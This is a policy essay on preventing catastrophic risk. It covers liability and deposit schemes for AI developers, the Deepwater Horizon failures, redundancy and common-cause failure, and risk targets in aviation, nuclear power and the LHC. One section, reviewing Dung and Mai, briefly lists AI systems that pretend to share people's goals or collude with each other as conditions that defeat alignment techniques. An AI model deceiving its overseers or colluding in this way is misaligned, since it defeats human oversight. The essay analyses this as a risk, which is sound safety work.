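But van der Merwe and his co-authors doubt that liability could be the main safeguard. Besides the judgment-proof problem, they point out that some harms, such as interference in elections, may not produce an injury that anyone can sue over. Victims may also never learn that AI was involved, for example when a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. Like Trout, they worry about a winner's curse, so they want rules that bind every developer, however safe it thinks its models are.

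Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability would discourage innovation whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly instead of excusing developers from liability for the harm.

Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If AI companies buy liability insurance that covers the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, and the extra cost may exceed the gain in safety. This is a reason for caution about strict liability for everyday injuries, but it is a weaker objection to liability for catastrophic risk, because most victims of a catastrophe would have little insurance to duplicate.

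Glaeser and Shleifer's model of subversion helps to compare the two positions. In the earlier example of a developer that could spend $1 billion a year on precautions, strict liability for catastrophes alone required a penalty of $125 billion. If near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes and the same precautions reduce their probability from 10% to 2%, a penalty of $12.5 billion is enough. That is much smaller, but still more than the $10 billion the developer could pay to escape any penalty, whereas the regulator needed a fine of only $2 billion.

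For the largest risks, this favours van der Merwe and his co-authors, if a regulator can recognise carelessness. If it cannot, Weil's damages could give developers a reason to take precautions that no rule yet requires. Their positions are closer in practice than they seem, because Weil's insurance requirement would stop some models before they did any harm.

### Sharing the bill among rivals

Friedman proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for damage that one of them could not pay for. He borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurance companies cover the obligations of insurers that fail. Each AI company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

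Joint liability would add only a limited amount of money. If five companies could each pay $500 billion, they could cover a quarter of a $10 trillion disaster, while one company could cover a twentieth. In reply to a reader who had suggested joint liability, Weil estimated that it would raise the largest harm companies could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

Friedman puts more weight on the incentive to watch competitors. Companies might agree on safety practices, share research or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. But the proposed measures of riskiness are crude, since a company that doubled its spending on safety but used the same computing power would owe the same share.

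Sharing the bill could also create moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything. He has reservations about this rule because bankrupting a developer could send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous one. An alternative is to collect from rivals sooner and treat their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. Either version depends on courts finding a company liable, so the plan cannot replace the reforms Weil wants.

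### Money posted before deployment

A government could also charge developers before anything goes wrong, so that it would not have to wait for a near miss or risk a developer going bankrupt before paying. Trout suggests a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Weil is sceptical of such charges because nobody can yet measure in advance how dangerous a system is.

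Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a deposit that the developer would lose if it deployed an unsafe system. In Tan's model, two rivals race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes the whole prize, worth V, after spending I on development. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each rival suffers a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

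Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out when a company chooses between leading and following. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do it whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. For the two rivals together, deployment is worthwhile only if V is greater than

(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

Suppose that I is $100 billion, π is 80% and D is $10 trillion. Each rival would deploy for a prize of just over $125 billion, but deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds $5.125 trillion.

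A deposit breaks the tie because only the leader can lose it. If the leader loses it whenever the system proves unsafe, the deposit that makes the leader wait for the right moment is

deposit = 2D

In the example, the deposit would be $20 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help. A deposit of $100 billion would raise the prize needed for deployment only from $125 billion to $150 billion. It would be exactly the right size for a disaster that cost each rival $50 billion.

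Tan also describes a different rule, under which the developer loses the deposit if it deploys without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows. The equations do not fit this rule. If an uncertified developer is sure to lose its money, the deposit needs to equal only the expected harm to both rivals:

deposit = 2(1 − π)D

That is $4 trillion in the example, which is still impossible to post. But for Weil's 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it is $2 billion, the same as his punitive damages. A large developer could post that much, and a government could take it without waiting for an injury.

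The model counts only the losses of the two rivals. If they are companies, nearly all the victims are outsiders, so 2D is too small. If they are the United States and China, 2D includes more of the harm, but no regulator has the authority to require a deposit from them. A country might also decide that winning the race is worth losing the deposit. Tan would therefore combine deposits with an agreement to share the winner's gains, so that the country that came second would lose less.

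The model also shows a weakness in Friedman's plan. Under ordinary liability, a disaster would bankrupt only the company that caused it, which gives each company a reason not to deploy first. Under Friedman's plan, a $10 trillion disaster would bankrupt all five companies whoever caused it, so a company could not protect itself by waiting while a rival deploys. For disasters that large, the plan helps only if companies can restrain one another. In a $600 billion disaster, the responsible company would lose $500 billion and the other four only $25 billion each if they split the rest equally, so waiting would still be much safer.

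A deposit scheme would rely heavily on whoever certifies the systems. A developer that obtained a certificate would get its deposit back, even if the certifier had missed a danger. The scheme is therefore a form of prior approval with a large penalty for ignoring it, and would be no more reliable than the safety tests behind the certificate.

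## Deepwater Horizon and the limits of redundancy

A government that does not trust any single institution to stop a catastrophe can assign several to watch the same activity. Engineers call this redundancy, and it works only if the safeguards do not all fail together. Offshore oil drilling in the United States seemed to have such redundancy in 2010, with a federal regulator, a liability law and emergency equipment with its own backups. On April 20 of that year, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea.

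### A regulator with two jobs

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to find out what caused the blowout. It concluded in January 2011 that BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton could have prevented it. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by the three companies, which it said cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry.

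The commission also blamed the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). MMS leased the seabed and collected the revenue, but it also issued permits, inspected rigs and enforced safety rules. A 1978 law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while protecting people and the environment. Politicians wanted the lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits, so MMS often put development ahead of protection. It was also short of money and experts. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, said federal regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

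The rules had large gaps. Before the explosion, the crew misread a negative-pressure test, which checks a well's seal by lowering the pressure inside and watching for leaks. MMS did not require this test or say how to do it, according to the commission's report, excerpted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The National Academies add that no official had to review critical test data.

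MMS had tried under several administrations to make companies manage their risks under a documented safety system. The industry objected, and no such rule existed until September 2010. Industry objections also defeated a plan to collect more data on accidents, so companies had no legal duty to report near misses. Regulators would therefore have had little data with which to apply Weil's proposal to charge for near misses. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

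### The $75 million cap

Liability was supposed to be a second safeguard. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company that spills oil must pay the full cost of cleanup. But for an offshore well, the Act capped other damages, such as lost income and harm to wildlife, at $75 million. Companies had to show they could pay between $35 million and $150 million. A trust fund, funded by a tax on oil, could add up to $1 billion.

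BP waived the liability cap in 2010 and put $20 billion into a fund for private victims. It would probably have lost the cap's protection anyway. The cap does not apply to a company that was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety rule, or failed to report the spill or help clean it up, and a federal judge ruled in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. The cap did not limit civil penalties or criminal fines. BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for $20.8 billion, and in January 2018 it estimated the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion.

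BP could pay because it had net assets of about $100 billion before the spill, but it still suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of property. The commission thought a company with less money might have gone bankrupt long before paying everyone. A driller with $5 billion could have covered less than 8% of BP's bill, and a spill twice as expensive would have left BP itself unable to pay in full.

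A liability cap that does not hold after an accident may still do harm beforehand if companies count on it. The exceptions should limit this problem, since a company that breaks a safety rule loses its protection. But weak regulation weakened this threat of liability. MMS had no rule for the negative-pressure test, for example, so victims would have to prove gross negligence instead of a broken rule.

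The two safeguards also shared a political weakness. Congress set the cap, left it unchanged for 20 years and controlled the regulator's budget. The commission found that the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted stronger oversight or failed to support it.

The commission wanted Congress to raise the liability cap significantly. Opponents warned that insurers would withdraw and small companies would have to leave the Gulf. Supporters replied that a company unable to pay for its accidents should leave. The commission saw some merit in both arguments and suggested that small companies could form a mutual insurance pool, with higher premiums for riskier drillers. Congress did not act, and in 2014 the Interior Department raised the cap only for inflation, to about $134 million.

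### What a second safeguard is worth

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlapping institutions in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He attacked the view that two agencies doing the same job waste money. Engineers knew how to build a system more reliable than any of its parts, and Landau thought governments could do the same. He saw the US Constitution as an example because it divides power among two legislative chambers, a president, the courts and the states.

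Suppose a safeguard misses 10% of dangers. If a second one also misses 10% and fails independently of the first, both miss only 1%. A third like it lowers that to 0.1%. If each layer costs the same, each equal increase in spending cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. High dikes were such a bargain because their costs and risks followed the same pattern.

But safeguards can also have a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness disables several at once. Let f be each layer's failure rate and β the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. With n layers, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

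βf + ((1 − β)f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as layers are added, but the first does not shrink at all. If a fifth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, the results are:

| Layers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure if a fifth have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Consider again an activity with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. One layer leaves an expected loss of $10 billion a year. With the shared cause, a second layer reduces this to $2.64 billion, but a third saves only another $590 million. Making the first two layers less alike could save more than adding a third. If a tenth of their failures had a shared cause instead of a fifth, the saving would be $830 million. If the share stayed at a fifth, no number of layers could bring the loss below $2 billion a year, or $20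 billion if the disaster would cost $100 trillion.

The Deepwater Horizon's last line of defence was its blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed with blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Two control pods could each trigger the blades, and WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* describes them as identical. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found wiring faults in both. Business Insurance (2014) reports that the preventer could probably have sealed the well despite these faults, but the pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, so the blades could not cut all the way through. A third pod would not have helped, because it would have operated the same blades.

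### Who has to agree

Landau's argument was about keeping a system working. Reviewers of a dangerous activity can also raise false alarms, so the effect of adding another reviewer depends on what happens when reviewers disagree.

The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann worked this out in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints in its booster rockets. Each joint had a second ring in case the first failed, but the cold affected both. Engineers at the booster manufacturer had advised against launching in such cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

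Heimann compared reviewers arranged in series with reviewers arranged in parallel. In series, every reviewer must approve a launch. This reduces missed dangers but adds false alarms, because any one reviewer can stop a launch, whether it is dangerous or safe. In parallel, approval from any one reviewer is enough, and the effects are reversed. He argued that changes in NASA's organisation had made the agency more likely to approve a dangerous launch, at a time when politicians were pressing it to fly on schedule.

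Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangers and raises a false alarm over 10% of safe activities, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two, and both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two, and either can approve | 19% | 1% |
| Three, and a majority must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three, and all must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

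The majority rule reduces both kinds of failure but requires two more reviewers. Whether unanimity is better depends on the stakes. If the activity is worth $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of disaster, requiring all three reviewers to approve costs an extra $12.15 billion a year in false alarms. That is worth paying only if the disaster would cost more than $45 trillion. A $10 trillion disaster would therefore not justify giving every reviewer a veto, though a smaller benefit or a more likely disaster would lower the threshold.

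Parallel approval can also arise without anyone choosing it. If an AI developer can launch a product from any of ten countries, it needs approval from only one. If each country's regulator independently misses 10% of dangerous products, the chance that at least one would approve a given dangerous product is about 65%. Adding regulators then reduces safety, unless countries that reject the product can keep it out.

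### When extra guards do harm

Terrorist attacks led many people to call for more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make a plant less secure, for three reasons.

Sagan pointed out that adding guards can cause a security system to fail, because a guard may be an insider who helps thieves or saboteurs. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being such an insider, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 100 has about a 9.5% chance. Adding auditors might create the same problem in AI oversight if each one needs access to a dangerous model, because any of them could steal it.

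Guards may also relax when they know that others are on duty. Two independent guards who each miss 10% of intruders miss 1% together. If relying on each other raises each guard's miss rate to 20%, they miss 4% together. If it rises above about 32%, the pair would miss more than one attentive guard would.

The third danger is that people take more risks because they feel protected. In the earlier example, adding a second layer that shared some causes of failure with the first cut the joint failure rate from 10% to 2.64%. If the firm responded by letting the yearly chance of a dangerous event rise from 1% to 3.8%, the whole benefit would disappear. The commission found a similar effect in the Gulf, where years without a major crisis had given companies a false sense of security as they moved into deeper water.

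These mechanisms do not always outweigh the benefit of another safeguard, and Sagan's argument includes no general estimate of how large their effects are. They are most worrying where each institution knows that the others exist but not how well they work. A regulator may assume that insurers have checked a firm's safety, while the insurers assume that the regulator has.

### Separating inspectors from investigators

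Capture is another common cause, because a firm that wins over an agency weakens everything the agency does. Dividing the agency's work might help. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares one agency that both inspects firms and investigates their accidents with two agencies that do one job each.

In the model, a careless firm can bribe an inspector to stay silent, perhaps with the promise of a job. To prevent this, the government must offer the inspector a reward at least as valuable as the bribe for reporting carelessness. Bribes lose some of their value because the parties have to hide them, and large bribes lose a greater share than small ones.

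If one agency both inspects the firm and investigates accidents, the firm can pay it a modest bribe whatever happens later. If separate agencies do these jobs, an honest investigator might discover the bribe after an accident. The firm and the inspector can then count on a payment only when no investigation succeeds. The firm has to pay more in those cases to make up for the cases where an investigation does succeed, and more of the money is wasted.

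Suppose the inspector's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and a bribe of b million dollars is worth b − 0.02b² million to the inspector. With a single agency, the firm would pay up to $10 million, which is worth $8 million to the inspector, so the reward for honesty must be $8 million. Now suppose separate agencies inspect and investigate, a careless firm has a 40% chance of an accident, and an investigator learns the truth half the time. The bribe is then paid in 80% of cases. The firm would pay up to $12.5 million each time, which is worth $9.375 million to the inspector, or $7.5 million on average, so the required reward falls by $500,000.

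The benefit of separation depends on how often there is something to investigate. If the chance of an accident were 1% instead of 40%, separation would save only about $10,000. Where disasters are rare, an independent investigator adds little protection against capture unless it also examines near misses.

The result also requires that hiding a large bribe waste a greater share of it than hiding a small one. Otherwise, separation would make no difference. Hiriart and colleagues also assume that the two agencies do not collude with each other. If the firm can plan to bribe both, the government has to reward the investigator as well, which reduces the saving.

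Canada made this change in aviation. Its Department of Transport had set safety rules, licensed airlines, run airports and air traffic control, and investigated crashes. People worried that it was too close to the industry to judge its own part in an accident, so the government created the independent Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

After the oil spill, the US government split the Minerals Management Service into one body that collected revenue, one that leased the seabed and one that enforced safety. The commission wanted a more independent safety agency, because it thought the plan still left all three bodies in a department under pressure to increase production.

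The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order of July 10, 2026, partly reversed the breakup of MMS. It reunited leasing and safety enforcement in one bureau but left revenue collection separate. The department said that the two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems, and that the stricter safety rules adopted since the spill would stay in force. It also argued that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies rather than the way MMS was organised.

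That is a selective account of the commission's findings. It blamed the companies for the immediate causes, but it also said that combining so many duties had weakened MMS and made it easier to influence. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that people who had investigated the old regulator warned against the merger. Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's auditors to examine it, and *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, notes that the administration also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by 20 percent. Some of the duplication was probably wasteful, as Landau's opponents would have expected. But the merger puts the people who want more drilling and the people who can stop it under the same director, so pressure on one person can now affect both.

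### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

AI developers also rely on several layers of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend, fail independently. If ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time always failed together, they would protect less well than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

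Dung and Mai took seven techniques and considered whether each would be vulnerable to seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps
- a system learns early in training to pretend that it shares people's goals
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave much more widely
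- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations

Their table gives these totals:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
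| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust the internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

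Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest and easiest techniques to add to existing models, but they share five weaknesses. Stacking them is therefore a little like adding control pods to the blowout preventer, since the backups could fail for the same reasons. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they would cost much more or produce less capable systems, so competing companies have little reason to use them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, though both could fail if a system generalises dangerously from its training. It is still unclear whether developers can combine them in practice.

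Dung and Mai ran no experiments, and they call their ratings exploratory and uncertain. Some ratings do not match their own discussion. For instance, they rate iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in the table but write in the text that it may be prone to both. More importantly, the table shows which conditions could defeat a technique but not how likely those conditions are, so it does not give a value for β. Three techniques with the same five weaknesses might still rarely fail together if the conditions that defeat them are rare.

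The study also leaves out safeguards that work after training, such as monitoring a model's behaviour or restricting what it can do. These might fail for different reasons, so failures could overlap less across all of a developer's safeguards than across these seven. Dung and Mai's practical advice still applies. A mediocre technique with unusual weaknesses can add more safety than a better one that fails in the same circumstances as the rest.

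### Several laws and the same incidents

Legal frameworks can overlap in the same way. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 with provisions of the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. They selected the incidents from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

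A program searched the reports for keywords suggesting that a company had monitored its system, reported the incident or taken other required steps. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring described in the AI Act. It classified 47 incidents, or 9.8%, as failures under at least two frameworks. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that several frameworks do not create a safety net by default.

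The conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. A news report that does not mention monitoring is poor evidence that there was none. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the NIST framework is voluntary. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how many accidents the frameworks prevented.

Another problem is that the overlap measure depends heavily on how many incidents fail each framework. For any two frameworks, Mumtaz and colleagues divide the number of incidents that failed both by the number that failed either, and get between 2.2% and 11.3%. They interpret these low figures as a sign that each framework covers partly different ground. But the reports contained so little about data protection that only about nine incidents counted as GDPR failures, compared with about 370 for the AI Act. Even if all nine had also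 failed the AI Act, the overlap would be only 2.4%. The reported minimum of 2.2% implies that at least eight did. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the figures provide almost no evidence about whether the two laws fail independently.

Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This comparison is partly circular, because the program used how an incident was detected as evidence of whether the company had monitored its system. Companies may also find and fix many problems that never reach a public database.

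Having many separate decision-makers can protect against one bad choice, but it does not ensure that anyone monitors the whole system. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of software that American courts use to predict whether offenders will reoffend. States choose their own tools, so one faulty product cannot corrupt sentencing across the country. But nobody monitors the tools nationally, and states do not share data on how well they work. A fault shared by several tools could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

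Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and litigants revealed the other 456 incidents in the database. These outsiders are a useful backup because they do not depend on a company's own procedures, but they can only report on systems they can see. A frontier model that a developer uses only internally would not have that protection.

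## Aviation, reactors and the Large Hadron Collider

Safeguards can't remove every chance of disaster, so somebody has to decide how small the remaining chance should be. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numbers for tolerable risk, which is the probability of harm that a society agrees to accept from an activity. Particle physicists have claimed far smaller probabilities than any regulator requires, and the argument over those claims helps to explain why a strict target may provide little protection.

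### One failure in a billion hours

American and European regulators expect each "catastrophic failure condition" on a large airliner, such as the loss of all flight controls, to occur less than about once in a billion flight-hours. The target applies to each kind of system failure, not to crashes in general, many of which result from storms or pilots' mistakes.

Regulators derived the number from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from system failures. The regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate:

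(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody can check this rate by testing, because one aeroplane would have to fly for 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. As with the blowout preventer's two control pods, that result is wrong if the computers share a weakness.

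The limits are looser for failures that would do less harm. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, may occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work harder and might injure passengers, may occur no more than once in 100,000. For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, American guidance accepts a catastrophic failure once in a million flight hours.

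The number of disasters a year depends on the hours of operation as well as the hourly rate. If system failures caused one crash in 10 million hours, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have five crashes a year on average. Copies of a popular AI model might together run for 10 billion hours a year, so a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per hour would mean an average of ten catastrophes a year. A yearly limit for the whole industry would therefore make more sense than an hourly one.

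### One in 10,000 and one in a million

British nuclear limits instead apply to the chance that a plant will kill a particular person in a given year. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first published them in 1988. A risk to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that a risk between the two is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond nuclear power.

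*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a similar upper limit from the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. He suggested a ceiling of 100 deaths a year per million people because people already accept about that much risk in everyday life.

The duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a filter at a plant would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 10,000 nearby residents from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent 0.4 deaths a year on average, a benefit of £800,000 a year if preventing a death is worth £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a filter that cost £1 million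 a year, but the ALARP duty would require it. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the operator would have to pay up to £8 million a year.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also gives its inspectors numerical targets for accidents. These are reference levels rather than legal limits, and operators may use other methods. A plant can therefore meet every target and still break the law by refusing a cheap improvement. This duty has an advantage over a simple threshold, which gives a firm no reason to do better once it has passed. The duty also becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. Halving a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster would save $5 million a year on average, and a factor of ten would justify spending up to $50 million a year on the precaution.

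Even engineers find these numbers confusing. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) criticises how industry uses them. One easy mistake is to compare the limit for a person's total risk with the risk from a single hazard. A neighbour who faces ten hazards of 1 in 50,000 each has a total risk of about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000, although each hazard looks tolerable on its own.

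### Should limits tighten faster than the death toll?

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people would die together. If an accident at a plant has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a neighbour, that neighbour's risk is the same whether the accident would kill only them or everyone on Earth. Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the probability of an accident that kills many people.

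HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If this limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, N, it is 0.01/N a year. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites use 0.001/N², so the limit is a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended in proportion | Dutch guideline |
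|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The last row goes far beyond anything the regulators had in mind. In every other row, the proportional rule allows the same average loss of 0.01 deaths a year. The Dutch rule allows 0.0001 deaths a year from accidents that kill ten people and a hundredth of that from accidents that kill 1,000.

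People who favour the proportional rule argue that a death matters equally however many others die at the same time. If a government pays more to prevent 1,000 deaths in one accident than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents, more people will die overall. People who favour a faster rule reply that a large accident can also overwhelm hospitals, empty a city or end an industry.

But a government could add those harms to the loss and keep the proportional rule, which seems better than squaring the death toll and hoping the result is about right. Van Dantzig's extra factor for national ruin worked this way. Such a factor is hardest to choose for human extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing.

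The right tolerance also depends on how the cost of safety grows. A proportional rule suited van Dantzig's dikes because every halving of the risk cost the same. If each halving costs more than the last, even a proportional rule lowers the tolerated risk too fast as the stakes rise.

### A strict target and a weak check

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The aeroplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

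The one-in-a-billion target should have ruled out this design, but Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure instead of a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. That raised the permitted failure rate from one in a billion hours to one in 100,000. Boeing later let MCAS move the horizontal tail about four times as far, but important officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know about the change.

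The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives called the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient". Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aeroplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded them three days after the second crash.

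By then, the fleet had been in service for less than two years and had probably flown fewer than two million hours. Two crashes in that time is a rate of at least one in a million hours, a thousand times the target for a catastrophic failure. A stricter target, such as one in 10 billion, would not have helped, because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong category.

Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know more about their aeroplanes than government inspectors do, and airliners have become very safe under this system. But a failure's rating determines how closely anyone examines it, so the maker has the most to gain from an optimistic rating. Most improvements in aviation come after people have died, including Congress's strengthening of the FAA's oversight of delegated work at the end of 2020.

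### The argument that a collider was safe

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together, started up in 2008. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN, which runs the collider, asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to review the machine's safety. They found no reason for concern, and a panel of outside scientists endorsed their review.

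The main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce, and have not destroyed them. But particles made by cosmic rays move fast and might pass through the Earth harmlessly, while those made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, therefore gave three arguments about black holes:

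- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which still exists.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

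Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, questioned what such a number means. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. To find the actual probability, one must also allow for the chance that the argument is flawed:

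P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

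### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and his co-authors thought a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw was optimistic. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a medicine about 1% to 2% of the time.

An argument may fail because of a mistake in its calculations, its model of the situation or the theory behind the model. American physicists made a modelling mistake before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They understood the theory but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

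The safety argument for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, was flawed. One influential analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year.

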